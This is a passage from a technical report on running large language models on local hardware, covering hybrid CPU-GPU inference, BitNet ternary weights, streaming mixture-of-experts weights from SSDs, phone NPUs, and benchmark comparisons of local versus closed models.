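The CPU and the GPU still spend much of their time waiting for each other. Chen and colleagues reduced this waiting by delaying some experts, so that the GPU starts the next layer while the CPU finishes them, and the model adds their results one layer late. This changes the model's calculations slightly. Delaying six of the eight experts lowered the average score on LiveBench, a broad set of tests, by 0.5%, compared with 13.3% when the same six were skipped. With 16-bit weights, the delay raised decoding speed from 5.9 to about 7.8 tokens per second.

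Wang and colleagues built a faster system in 2026 with two of AMD's cheaper EPYC chips, 1.15 TB of memory and one or two RTX 5090s. The table compares DeepSeek results from mixed CPU-GPU systems with Intel's CPU-only run. The speeds in the first row are for an early version of KTransformers and come from its documentation.

| System | GPU | Weights | Prefill (tokens/s) | Decode (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
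| KTransformers, two 32-core Xeons | 14 GB of memory used | 4-bit | 255 | 11.3 |
| KTransformers on Wang and colleagues' machine | RTX 5090 | 4-bit | not comparable | 22 |
| Wang and colleagues' system | RTX 5090 | 4-bit | not reported | 28 |
| Wang and colleagues' system | RTX 5090 | 8-bit | up to 1,200 | 21.5 |
| Intel's SGLang test | none | 8-bit | 543 | 14.7 |

In the 8-bit test, the experts took 28 milliseconds per token, about 60% of the total time. The CPU read 20.4 GB for them in that time, which is about 730 GB/s, or roughly 60% of the rated bandwidth. Wang and colleagues expect decode speed to be nearly proportional to memory bandwidth.

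For long prompts, the CPU instead streams the experts' weights to the GPU, which does all the arithmetic. Moving the whole 8-bit model through a current PC slot takes at least 10 seconds, so the CPU does the work for prompts of up to 4,000 tokens. The transfer is worthwhile for a 32,000-token prompt because each expert's weights are then used for about a thousand tokens. The system starts to answer such a prompt within 30 seconds, while the CPU alone takes longer than that for prompts only slightly over 4,000 tokens.

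A ban on all discrete GPUs would therefore slow this design mainly in prefill. In decode, the CPU would have to read 37 GB per token instead of 20.4 GB. At the same 730 GB/s, it could reach almost 20 tokens per second, although Intel's CPU-only result suggests the real speed would be lower. A ban limited to data-center GPUs would have almost no effect, since Chen and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V3 with a 16 GB gaming card. LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) describes adding these routines to SGLang, so the approach no longer depends on one research group's program.

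### BitNet: weights of −1, 0 and 1

Another way to suit a model to a CPU is to train it with weights that can take only a few values. Ordinary quantization rounds the weights after training, and accuracy falls quickly below 4 bits per weight. BitNet b1.58, a Microsoft design, restricts most weights to −1, 0 and 1 during training, so the model learns to work within that limit. The name comes from the information in a choice among three values, which is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

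With these weights, multiplication becomes addition. Multiplying by 1 leaves a number unchanged, multiplying by −1 reverses its sign, and multiplying by 0 removes it. Suppose four weights are 1, 0, −1 and 1, and the matching numbers for the current token are 3, 5, 2 and 4:

(1 × 3) + (0 × 5) + (−1 × 2) + (1 × 4) = 3 − 2 + 4 = 5

The program only has to add 3 and 4, then subtract 2. It applies a scale factor once at the end, as llama.cpp does for each block.

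On existing CPUs, these models gain more from their smaller files than from avoiding multiplication, because the chips multiply small integers about as fast as they add them. *Bitnet.cpp* (2025) describes Microsoft's software for these models, in which one routine still uses multiply-and-add instructions and others use lookup tables. Two weights have only nine possible combinations, so the program can calculate all nine sums for a pair of token numbers and reuse them for every row of the matrix. Several routines reproduce the trained model's results exactly.

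*1-bit AI Infra* (2024) reports that the software sped up inference on Arm CPUs by 1.37 to 5.07 times, with the largest speedups on larger models, and cut energy use by 55% to 70%. It also reports that the software ran a 100-billion-parameter BitNet model on a single CPU at 5 to 7 tokens per second. At 2 bits per weight, that speed requires reading the weights from memory at 125 to 175 GB/s, so an ordinary desktop with two memory modules would have been slower.

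The 100-billion-parameter run tested only speed, because nobody had trained a useful BitNet model of that size. Microsoft's main release, covered in the *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025), has 2 billion parameters. Another group converted the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to BitNet by training it further. *Implementation and Evaluation of BitNet Inference on a CGLA by Signed-Int4 Instructions* (September 2026) still used the 2-billion-parameter model as its reference, which suggests that no large BitNet model has come into wide use.

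A 400-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained with three-valued weights would take up 100 GB at 2 bits per weight and fit in a home desktop with 128 GB of memory. But someone would first have to train it, which takes a data center full of GPUs or similar chips. Users cannot get the same result by rounding DeepSeek-R1's weights to three values at home.

### Models larger than memory

If a model does not fit in memory, the software can leave most of it on the SSD and read weights as it needs them. *LLM in a flash* (2023), a paper from Apple, develops this idea. In the models it used, many of a layer's units, called neurons, output zero for a given token, so the software can skip their weights. The software also keeps in memory the weights of neurons that recent tokens used, since the next token is likely to need many of them again. SSDs handle long reads much better than scattered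 short ones, so the software stores each neuron's row of one matrix beside the matching column of another and fetches both in one read.

These methods ran models up to twice the size of the available memory. Compared with loading the weights each time, they were up to 4 times as fast on a CPU and up to 20 times as fast on a GPU. PowerInfer-2, a 2024 system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, used a similar approach on phones, keeping frequently used neurons in memory and reading the rest from flash storage.

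Mixture-of-experts models are easier to stream because the routing network determines which weights each token needs. In March 2026, the developer Dan Woods ran Qwen3.5-397B, a 397-billion-parameter model, on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory. According to Willison (2026), in *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally*, Woods gave Apple's paper to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which ran 90 experiments and wrote the software. The software, Flash-MoE, does the arithmetic on the Mac's built-in GPU. At 4 bits, the model takes up 209 GB on the SSD.

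The speed limit has the same form as the decode ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ SSD speed ÷ bytes read from the SSD per token

*Zero Python, Zero Frameworks, 397 Billion Parameters* (2026) gives the figures for the second term. For each token, the program uses 4 experts in each of 60 layers, and each expert takes up about 6.75 MB:

4 × 60 × 6.75 MB ≈ 1.6 GB per token

A fast laptop SSD reads about 7 GB/s, which would allow 4.3 tokens per second. But the operating system keeps recently used experts in spare memory, and InsiderLLM's *Your SSD Is the New GPU* (2026) reports that this memory serves about 71% of expert requests. That leaves about 0.47 GB per token to read from the SSD, which raises the limit to 15 tokens per second.

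In *Flashchat*, a modified version of the program, fiveangle reports a measured speed of 4.36 tokens per second. The SSD was therefore delivering only about 2 GB/s on average, probably partly because the steps must run one after another. The program cannot request a layer's experts until the routing network has chosen them, and the GPU cannot finish the layer until they arrive.

The speed also depends on using fewer experts per layer than the model's normal 10. Using all 10 would require reading 2.5 times as much data, so the model would probably run at less than 2 tokens per second. Woods reported that quality fell sharply only at 3 experts, but Willison found that the description of the tests lacked detail. An earlier version with 2-bit experts reached 5.5 tokens per second but could not reliably call outside tools, which an AI agent has to do.

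Six days later, Willison (2026) reported that other developers had tried the method on different machines. The Mac mini figure comes from *flash-moe*, another version of the program.

| Model | Machine | Decode (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 35-billion-parameter mixture of experts | $600 Mac mini | over 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, 4-bit | MacBook Pro, 48 GB | 4.36 |
| Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion parameters | M4 Max, 128 GB | about 1.7 |
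| Qwen3.5-397B | iPhone | 0.6 |

The Kimi result must also involve shortcuts or heavy caching. At 4.5 bits each, the model's 32 billion active parameters take up 18 GB. Reading all of them 1.7 times per second would require about 31 GB/s, several times what a fast SSD delivers.

Streaming a dense model from an SSD is slow because every token needs all the weights. A 70-billion-parameter dense model at 4.5 bits takes up 39 GB, so reading it at 7 GB/s takes more than 5 seconds per token. Long prompts are slow even with mixture-of-experts models, because the tokens together use nearly the whole model. Reading Qwen3.5-397B from the SSD once takes at least 30 seconds.

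The iPhone had far less memory than a laptop for keeping recently used experts. At 0.6 tokens per second, a 200-token answer takes five and a half minutes, and 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than two hours. For everyday use, a phone needs a model small enough to fit in its memory.

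## Phones: language models on Snapdragon and Apple chips

A phone chip has a CPU, a GPU and an NPU, as a Mac's chip does, but the phone has less memory, a small battery and no fan. Most published measurements come from phones with Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips, because more software supports their NPU than any other phone NPU. The Snapdragon NPU can process a long prompt very quickly, but it speeds up text generation much less.

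### Inside Qualcomm's Hexagon NPU

Qualcomm's Hexagon NPU has a few control cores that direct two kinds of arithmetic unit. The vector units apply one operation to a row of numbers at a time, much like a CPU's vector instructions. The matrix units multiply whole blocks of numbers, called tiles. According to *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (Hao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a Hexagon NPU has four to six vector units and one or two matrix units, and a tile of 16-bit numbers is a 32 × 32 grid that takes up 2 KB.

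The matrix unit provides nearly all of the NPU's speed. On the Xiaomi 15, Cai and colleagues measured about 8 trillion 16-bit operations per second on the matrix unit, 24 times the 0.33 trillion they measured on the vector units. With 8-bit integers, the matrix unit reached 16 trillion.

Published peak figures are much higher. *Accelerating Mobile Language Model via Speculative Decoding and NPU-Coordinated Execution* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists 73 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the NPU in the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, a generation older than the Xiaomi 15's chip. It lists 60 trillion for a MediaTek NPU and 35 trillion for the NPU in Apple's A18.

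The matrix unit can read only from an 8 MB on-chip memory. A 4-billion-parameter model needs more than 2 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, so the NPU has to load the weights in pieces. A separate copying circuit can fetch the next piece from main memory while the matrix unit works on the current one. Software has to schedule each of these copies, whereas a CPU's cache fills automatically.

### Fitting a model to the NPU

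A CPU program can take a prompt of any length, but an NPU usually runs a static graph, which is a fixed list of operations on matrices of fixed sizes. Developers compile the graph before anyone uses the model.

A language model typically needs two graphs. The prefill graph processes the prompt in pieces of, for example, 256 tokens, and the software pads the last piece to full length. The decode graph processes one token at a time. Chen and colleagues found that decoding with the prefill graph was up to eight times slower, because nearly all the arithmetic went into padding. But their phones did not have enough spare memory to keep both graphs loaded, and switching between them took up 29% of decoding time in tasks with 1,000 tokens of context.

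The graph also fixes the maximum length of the text. If developers allow for 4,096 tokens, every step does as much computation as a 4,096-token text needs, even at the start of a conversation. Cai and colleagues found that raising the limit from 16 tokens to 4,096 slowed Llama 3.2 1B from 61.6 tokens per second to 47.0.

Quantization is another difficulty. Qualcomm's standard software allows only one scale for a whole row or column of a matrix, so its rounding is coarser than in llama.cpp's formats, which give each small block of weights its own scale. Hao and colleagues compared two 4-bit versions of Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The version with a separate scale for each small group of weights solved 32.6%, and the version made for Qualcomm's software solved 3.4%.

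Hao and colleagues' system keeps the small groups. It rearranges the weights in advance so that each group fits the layout of a tile. The vector units then use lookup tables to convert the 4-bit weights to 16-bit numbers just before the matrix unit uses them. This made the multiplication up to 19 times as fast as with an ordinary layout.

Developers can gain more speed by also rounding the intermediate results. GENIE, Qualcomm's program for running language models, can store these results as 16-bit integers. It applies one scale, chosen in advance, to a whole table of results, which may contain 262,144 numbers for 128 tokens of text. In Cai and colleagues' tests on two small Llama models, this more than doubled the speed of both prefill and decode and cut energy per token by more than half. However, perplexity rose by 4.7% on the 3-billion-parameter model and by 20.7% on the 1-billion-parameter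 one.

### One memory for three processors

The CPU, GPU and NPU all read the same memory chips, so the NPU's faster arithmetic does not raise the decode ceiling. But the NPU has two routes to that memory, and they differ in speed. On the Xiaomi 15, its vector units read main memory directly at 39.7 GB/s, compared with 57 to 60 GB/s for the CPU and GPU. The copying circuit moves data into the on-chip memory at 74 GB/s, and the NPU then reads it from there at 109 GB/s. If the NPU finishes copying each piece before it starts to read it, the two times add up:

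1 ÷ (1/74 + 1/109) ≈ 44 GB/s

If it copies the next piece while reading the current one, the limit rises to 74 GB/s, at most 30% more than the CPU gets. This speed is hard to reach, partly because the copying circuit runs at full speed only on pieces larger than 1 MB.

The NPU also depends on the CPU to start each operation. Cai and colleagues counted about 533 operations per token in decode and measured 20 to 30 microseconds for each round trip between the two processors. Without overlap, the trips would add 11 to 16 milliseconds per token. The Xiaomi 15's CPU needs about 10 milliseconds to read a 1-billion-parameter model stored at 4.5 bits per weight, so this delay could more than double the time per token. The delay matters much less for a 7-billion-parameter model, which takes at least 65 milliseconds to read.

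### Why the measurements disagree

In *When NPUs Are Not Always Faster* (May 2026), Li, Qi and Chen reported that the CPU was the better choice for prefill on a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 3. They ran four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters in llama.cpp with 4-bit weights. For prompts of about 1,280 tokens, the main matrix multiplications took 1.27 to 1.62 times as long on the NPU as on six CPU cores. In decode, the NPU was 5% to 20% faster. Most published systems instead use the NPU for prefill and often leave decode to the CPU or GPU.

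In July, Cai and colleagues released a comparison of five frameworks that largely explains the conflict over prefill. One of their phones, the Xiaomi 14, has the same chip as Li and colleagues' phone. The table shows the Xiaomi 14's speeds with Llama 3.2 3B, which both studies tested. MNN is a framework from Alibaba, and MLLM is an early framework for NPUs.

| Processor | Framework | Prefill (tokens/s) | Decode (tokens/s) |
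|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | llama.cpp | 58.6 | 17.1 |
| CPU | MNN | 113.1 | 23.7 |
| GPU | llama.cpp | 161.1 | 11.1 |
| NPU | llama.cpp | 15.3 | 3.9 |
| NPU | MNN | 440.1 | 7.5 |
| NPU | MLLM, with rounded intermediate results | 674.8 | not reported |

On the same chip, the NPU ran prefill at about a quarter of the CPU's speed in llama.cpp but nearly four times the CPU's speed in MNN. Cai and colleagues read llama.cpp's source code and found that its matrix multiplication used only the NPU's vector units. MNN and MLLM rely on Qualcomm's own library, which sends large multiplications to the matrix unit. The matrix unit, the NPU's fastest part, was therefore probably idle when Li and colleagues compared the NPU with the CPU. They attributed the slow prefill partly to immature code for the vector units.

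The framework mattered just as much on a newer phone, the OnePlus 15. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the NPU processed prompts at 1,464 tokens per second in GENIE, 701 in MNN and 115 in llama.cpp. MNN uses the same Qualcomm library as GENIE, but it was slower because it runs attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, on the CPU and has to pass data between the CPU and NPU.

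The two studies still disagree about decode speed. Li and colleagues found the NPU slightly faster than the CPU in llama.cpp, while the other study found it less than a quarter as fast as the CPU on the Xiaomi 14. The studies used different versions of llama.cpp and different settings, so the difference may be due more to the software than the chip. Individual figures from Cai and colleagues also call for some caution, because they give llama.cpp's decode speed on the OnePlus 15's NPU as 22.8 tokens per second in one place and 33.3 in another. A memory error also made llama.cpp's output on the NPU useless for two of the five models.

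llama.cpp has since closed most of the gap in prefill. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs*, measured 898 tokens per second with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, apparently on the NPU, compared with 1,473 for Qualcomm's software. In decode, llama.cpp was slightly ahead, at 19.6 tokens per second against 17.9.

In October, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?*, found that the fastest processor for decode depends on the model. They tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on a OnePlus 13T with a Snapdragon 8 Elite. The CPU ran MNN, and the NPU ran GenieX, a newer Qualcomm program. With 4,096 tokens of context, two of the models gave opposite results:

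| Model | CPU decode (tokens/s) | NPU decode (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2-500M | 60.5 | 39.9 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10.4 | 24.3 |

The difference comes mainly from attention. A model compares tokens in several attention heads at once, each with its own list of numbers. In Gemma 4 E2B, eight heads share the same stored keys and values, and each list has 512 numbers, so even a single new token gives the matrix unit a reasonably large multiplication. SmolVLM2's lists have fewer than 192 numbers, and for lists that short GenieX uses the vector units instead. Attention then took 7.4 milliseconds longer per token on the NPU than on the CPU, while the time for the other large part of each layer differed by only 0.1 milliseconds.

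Longer contexts also favor the NPU. With Qwen3.5-2B, the CPU computed attention faster for short texts, but the NPU was faster for long ones. These results could change with a different version of GenieX or with more CPU cores. SmolVLM2's CPU run used only two of the chip's eight cores.

The vector units can also slow prefill. After the matrix unit compares the tokens, the NPU has to calculate an exponential for every resulting score. The vector units have no instruction for exponentials, so they approximate each one with a series of multiplications and additions. For a 1,024-token prompt, one attention operation took 2.76 milliseconds. The step with the exponentials took 1.87 milliseconds and the matrix multiplications took 0.28, so a faster matrix unit would barely speed up attention.

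### Many answers at once

In ordinary decoding, the model processes one token per step, which fills one of the 32 rows in a tile. The matrix unit takes the same time whether the other 31 rows contain useful numbers or padding. Hao and colleagues used the spare rows to write several answers to the same question in parallel. At each step, the phone reads the weights once and adds one token to every answer.

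In Hao and colleagues' main method, best-of-N, a second model scores the finished answers and keeps the best one. Another method, beam search, scores partial answers and drops the weak ones. They tested both methods on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and took decode measurements on three OnePlus phones.

With best-of-N, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat the ordinary 3-billion-parameter version, and the 3-billion-parameter version beat the ordinary 7-billion-parameter one. With beam search, the smallest Qwen and Llama models roughly matched the 3-billion-parameter versions while using similar resources. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen used less energy to write eight answers at once than the 3-billion-parameter model used to write one, with comparable accuracy. Power on the OnePlus 12 stayed below 5 watts.

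The extra answers do take some extra time, because the system calculates the final scores for every word in the vocabulary on the CPU. With 16 answers, this step took about half the time. The comparison also counts only decoding time, so it apparently leaves out the time needed to run the scoring model, which itself has 1.5 billion parameters. The method suits mathematics because a scoring model can judge worked solutions fairly reliably. It has less basis for judging responses to open-ended requests, such as drafting a letter.

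Chen and colleagues used the same spare capacity to write a single answer faster, through speculative decoding. This technique had slowed down the Macs in Yemets and colleagues' main tests, but on a phone's NPU, checking several drafted tokens takes only slightly longer than checking one, as long as they fit in the tile. The system takes its drafts from documents already in the prompt, so it needs no second model. On tasks such as summarizing documents and answering questions about them, it ran 1.06 to 3.81 times as fast as the same framework without their changes. Part of that gain came from loading the decode graph during prefill.

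Wang, Sun and Ren (2026), in *Efficient On-Device Diffusion LLM Inference with Mobile NPU*, used a diffusion language model, which starts with a block of blank positions and fills them in over several passes, working on many positions at once. With an 8-billion-parameter model, one pass over 32 positions took 0.48 seconds on the NPU and 4.2 seconds on the CPU. The complete system was 17 to 42 times as fast as the CPU and up to 3.9 times as fast as an ordinary model of the same size. However, working in blocks lowered the model's score from 39% to 32.5% in a separate comparison on 200 GSM8K problems.

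Dong and colleagues built an agent that operates phone apps by choosing the next tap or swipe while writing little text. With Qualcomm's software, writing one token took as long as reading 82, so they listed the possible actions in the prompt, each with a letter. The model usually just chooses a letter, and writes text only when the action requires it or the choice is uncertain. This cut the time per step by up to 85% compared with an agent that writes out its reasoning.

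### Memory, heat and battery

High-end phones commonly have 12 or 16 GB of memory, which the model shares with the operating system and other apps. Small models leave plenty of room. In Hao and colleagues' system, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 took up 2.4 GiB with space for 4,096 tokens. In some designs, the KV cache can add a lot more. Yang and colleagues calculated that at 16,000 tokens it takes 0.1 GiB in Gemma 4 E2B but 2.5 GiB in NEO1.5-2B, which has fewer parameters.

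The Hexagon NPU uses 32-bit memory addresses, so one program session can reach at most 4 GB, even on a phone with 16 GB. On the Snapdragon 8 Gen 2, the usable space is only 2 GiB, which was too little for Hao and colleagues to run models with 3 billion parameters or more. Software can get around the limit by opening several sessions or by changing which part of memory the NPU can reach. Wang and colleagues changed the reachable part for their 8-billion-parameter model, but each change adds a delay.

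Apple also limits how much memory an iPhone app can use, but developers can request a higher limit through a permission. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) lists this permission in its references, along with another for sustained execution.

Heat is a bigger problem than memory in long tasks. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-2B work through the Wi-Fi settings on the OnePlus 13T from full-size screenshots, which took five steps and 146 seconds. The NPU reached 107°C, and the sensors that track the phone's outer surface reached 69°C, far above the study's reference temperature of 43°C. The phone slowed the NPU down in response. Summarizing a video from 512 small frames took two minutes and heated the surface sensors to 55°C.

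Most speed tests avoid this problem. Cai and colleagues cooled each phone's battery below 28°C before every test and kept the screen off, and the phones never slowed down. The speeds they measured are realistic for a short answer but too high for an agent that works for several minutes.

Battery use depends on the stage. The table shows the energy per token, converted to millijoules, for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on the OnePlus 15.

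| Processor and framework | Prefill (mJ per token) | Decode (mJ per token) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, llama.cpp | 15 | 97 |
| GPU, llama.cpp | 11 | 140 |
| NPU, GENIE | 5.6 | 320 |
| NPU, MLLM, with rounded intermediate results | 4.1 | 87 |

The NPU uses the least energy in prefill. In decode, it used more than three times as much energy as the CPU with GENIE, but slightly less with MLLM, which rounds the intermediate results. Li and colleagues found that running all the layers of Llama 3.2 3B on the NPU in llama.cpp drained the battery 22% to 51% faster than running them on the CPU alone. The increase was largest for the longest prompts.

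Much of this energy use is avoidable. Phones often keep the CPU at a high speed while it waits for the NPU, and keep the NPU active after it has finished. Cai and colleagues estimated that better settings would cut GENIE's energy use by about 53%. Decode would be 14% slower, and prefill would not slow down.

Larger models use much more energy. On the Xiaomi 17, the NPU ran the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 at 14.6 tokens per second while decoding, using about 0.4 joules per token. A 20-watt-hour phone battery holds 72,000 joules, so 5,000 tokens of reasoning would use about 3% of it and take nearly six minutes. An hour of continuous decoding would use about 30%. These figures cover only the chip, so the screen and other parts would use additional energy.

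### What phones run in late 2026

For everyday use, phones run models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola support models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters at 4 bits. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters also fit on phones with 16 GB of memory. Cai and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on Snapdragon phones from 2024 and 2025. At its fastest, it generated 13 to 17 tokens per second, about three times as fast as most people read. Qualcomm's newest chip supports mixture-of-experts models of up to 30 billion parameters, which is near the upper limit for phones unless the software streams weights from storage.

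Apple trained its built-in 2025 phone model, which had about 3 billion parameters, to work with 2-bit weights (Apple, 2025). Its successors arrived with iOS 27, released on September 14, 2026 (MacRumors, *iOS 27 Available Today With These 8 New Features*, 2026). Apple describes two versions that run on the device. AFM 3 Core is a dense model with 3 billion parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters, with 1 to 4 billion active at a time. It runs only on more powerful devices, such as the iPhone 17 Pro.

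The larger model stays in the phone's flash storage, and only the parts in use occupy memory. Streaming an ordinary mixture-of-experts model from flash is slow because the model selects new experts for every token. Apple's model selects experts once for each prompt and changes them only occasionally while it writes, so the phone rarely waits for storage. If the weights take 2 bits each, as in the 2025 model, the whole model needs about 5 GB of storage, but 4 billion active parameters need only 1 GB of memory. Christoffel (2026), in *Apple Intelligence now requires almost double the iPhone storage on latest models*, reports a jump in storage requirements, which is consistent with a larger model.

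Apple's human graders preferred AFM 3 Core's text answers on 45.6% of prompts and its predecessor's on 23.3%. Apple still sends harder requests, such as those requiring complex reasoning, to larger models in data centers.

Gemini Nano is Google's built-in model for phones. Neither Google nor Apple publishes the weights of its built-in models, but Google also makes open-weight models that fit on phones. Gemma 4 E2B, which Yang and colleagues tested, has about 4.6 billion parameters in its language part and takes up 2.5 GiB at 4 bits. Anyone can run such a model through an app that includes llama.cpp or a similar framework.

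### Who controls access to the NPU

Anyone can write programs for a phone's CPU, and standard interfaces such as OpenCL and Metal give apps access to the GPU. Access to the NPU depends much more on the company that designed it.

Qualcomm mainly offers AI Engine Direct, a closed-source library that runs complete models on the NPU. It also publishes a development kit with a compiler for Hexagon, but Hao and colleagues found that the matrix unit's instructions were undocumented. They worked out the 16-bit instructions by examining Qualcomm's compiled libraries and then published their own code. The missing documentation may help explain why llama.cpp's developers used only the vector units at first.

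Qualcomm has since become more open to outside software. According to Yang and colleagues, GenieX runs GGUF files through the Hexagon code in ggml, llama.cpp's library, and that code now uses the matrix unit. MediaTek, another large maker of phone chips, is more restrictive. Hao and colleagues note that the public cannot get its development kit, so there is little research on its NPUs.

For years, developers used Apple's Neural Engine through Core ML, an Apple framework that loads a converted model and divides the work among the chip's processors. In June 2026, Apple introduced Core AI for newer kinds of neural network. *Apple rebuilt its on-device AI stack at WWDC 2026* (2026) quotes Apple's documentation, which still directs developers to Core ML for other methods, such as decision trees.

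Core AI runs only on Apple's chips and offers one interface to the CPU, GPU and Neural Engine, according to InfoQ (2026). Apple's *What’s new in AI & machine learning* explains that Core AI automatically adapts each model to the device and can do most of the compilation in advance, so the model loads quickly. Developers can also use their own open-weight models, and Apple provides versions of popular ones such as Qwen and Mistral.

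A vendor could restrict what runs on its NPU, perhaps at a government's request, but people could still use the CPU and GPU. On the OnePlus 15, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 processed prompts at 1,411 tokens per second on the NPU and 172 on the GPU. Without the NPU, a 4,000-token document would take about 23 seconds to process on the GPU instead of 3. Decoding would slow only from 16.8 tokens per second on the NPU to 14.3 on the CPU.

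## What locally run models can do, and how much work they can carry

The machines in the previous sections matter for policy only if they can run models good enough for the work someone wants done and produce enough tokens per day to do it. A Mac with plenty of memory can be more capable than a gaming card because it can hold a better model. Data-center GPUs are much further ahead in total tokens per day than in single-user speed.

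### Stanford's test of a million queries

In *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues tested how many everyday queries open-weight models can answer on local hardware. They used more than 20 models with at most 20 billion active parameters, mainly from the Qwen3, gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and Granite 4.0 families. The hardware ranged from an iPhone 16 Pro to Nvidia's B200 data-center GPU and included an M4 Max Mac Studio with 128 GB of memory. For comparison, they tested three leading closed models of October 2025.

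About half of the queries were prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, taken from the WildChat collection. Nearly all the rest were reasoning questions, mostly in science, computing and mathematics. The table shows the share of queries each model answered correctly. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was the best single local model overall.

| Source | Queries | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 (closed) | At least one local model |
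|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (chat) | 500,000 | 89.2% | 81.9% | 97.8% |
| NaturalReasoning | 500,000 | 65.0% | 82.9% | 88.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 12,000 | 78.3% | 86.5% | 92.4% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 26,500 | 55.3% | 64.4% | 77.0% |

The study's best-known result is that local models can answer 88.7% of queries. That is roughly the plain average of the last column, which counts a query as solved if any of the 20-odd models got it right. To match that, a user would have to know in advance which model to ask for each query. Trying many models also inflates scores on multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so at least one of 20 models guessing at random would be right 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). The actual inflation is smaller because real models do much better than chance and share many of their mistakes. The overall figure for gpt-oss-120b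 alone, 71.3%, is a better guide to what one person would get.

The chat results are weak evidence of how well models handle difficult work. An answer counted as correct if an AI judge rated it at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, itself an open-weight model. GPT-5 scored lower than gpt-oss-120b by that standard, so the test mostly reflects which answers the judge prefers on easy requests. GPT-5 led by 18 points on the reasoning questions, which had reference answers.

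Local models have improved quickly. The best model the researchers chose for each year answered 23.2% of queries in 2023 (Mixtral 8x7B), 48.7% in 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B) and 71.3% in 2025. Part of the increase comes from larger memory. The researchers paired the first two models with Nvidia workstation cards with 24 and 48 GB, and the third with the 128 GB Mac.

The study takes its title from a measure of efficiency:

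intelligence per watt = share of queries answered correctly ÷ average power in watts

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, and it was 1.4 times as high on the B200 as on the M4 Max with the same models. These figures are less reliable than the accuracy scores because they imply that the M4 Max's GPU drew about 350 watts when running Qwen3-8B but only about 170 when running the much larger gpt-oss-120b.

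All the main queries were single questions, without tools, long documents or follow-ups. Saad-Falcon and colleagues later added 245 agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps. MiniMax-M2.5, an open-weight model, ran in quantized form on the 128 GB Mac and at full precision on eight Nvidia H100 data-center GPUs. It completed 37.5% of the terminal tasks on the Mac and 39.7% on the GPUs. On general-assistant tasks, it scored 14.2% on the Mac and 16.4% on the GPUs. Both differences are within the margin of error, but the Mac took 11 times as long.

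### Months behind the best closed models

Epoch AI, a research group, measures local capability by how long ago the best closed model reached the same level. Using data up to August 2025, it compared models that fit on one high-end gaming card, such as the RTX 5090, with the best closed models on four benchmarks and found a lag of 6 to 12 months. For example, a version of Qwen3 30B from July 2025 scored 53 on a combined index, while OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scored 52. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

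Open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months, and *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Raschka's more recent *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

The estimate for gaming cards also applies to machines without one, because the same weights give essentially the same answers on any chip. A laptop or desktop with 32 GB of ordinary memory can hold nearly any model that fits on an RTX 5090. An ordinary desktop can run Qwen3 30B, a mixture-of-experts model, at a comfortable speed. EXAONE 4.0 32B, a dense model from LG, scored slightly higher on GPQA Diamond, the science test, but would run only about a tenth as fast.

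More memory should shorten the lag, probably to between the two estimates on a 128 GB machine and close to four months on a 512 GB Mac. The lag is longer on smaller machines. For example, gpt-oss-20b, which fits in 16 GB of memory, scored 62% on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, 11 months after OpenAI's o1-mini reached that level.

### What fits in 16, 128 and 512 GB

Saad-Falcon and colleagues' scores allow a direct comparison by memory size. The table averages the three tests that had reference answers.

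| Memory | Model | Size at 4 to 4.5 bits | Average score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | gpt-oss-20b | 12 GB | 63.2% |
| 128 GB | gpt-oss-120b | about 67 GB | 66.2% |
| 512 GB | Qwen3-235B | about 132 GB | 71.8% |
| Provider's data center | GPT-5 | not public | 77.9% |

Going from 16 GB to 512 GB of memory closed a little more than half the gap to GPT-5. Quantization lowers these scores somewhat, but a large model at low precision usually beats a small one at high precision. For example, Qwen3-14B at 4 bits and Qwen3-4B at 16 bits both take up about 8 GB. On SuperGPQA, the 14B model scored 49.0% and the 4B model scored 48.5%.

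Phones are weaker still. On an iPhone 16 Pro with 8 GB of memory, the 4-bit Qwen3-4B answered 38.0% of a sample of queries and took 37 seconds per query. On the M4 Max, it answered 44.5% and took 3.5 seconds per query. The model answered fewer queries on the phone partly because the phone's software rounds the weights more coarsely.

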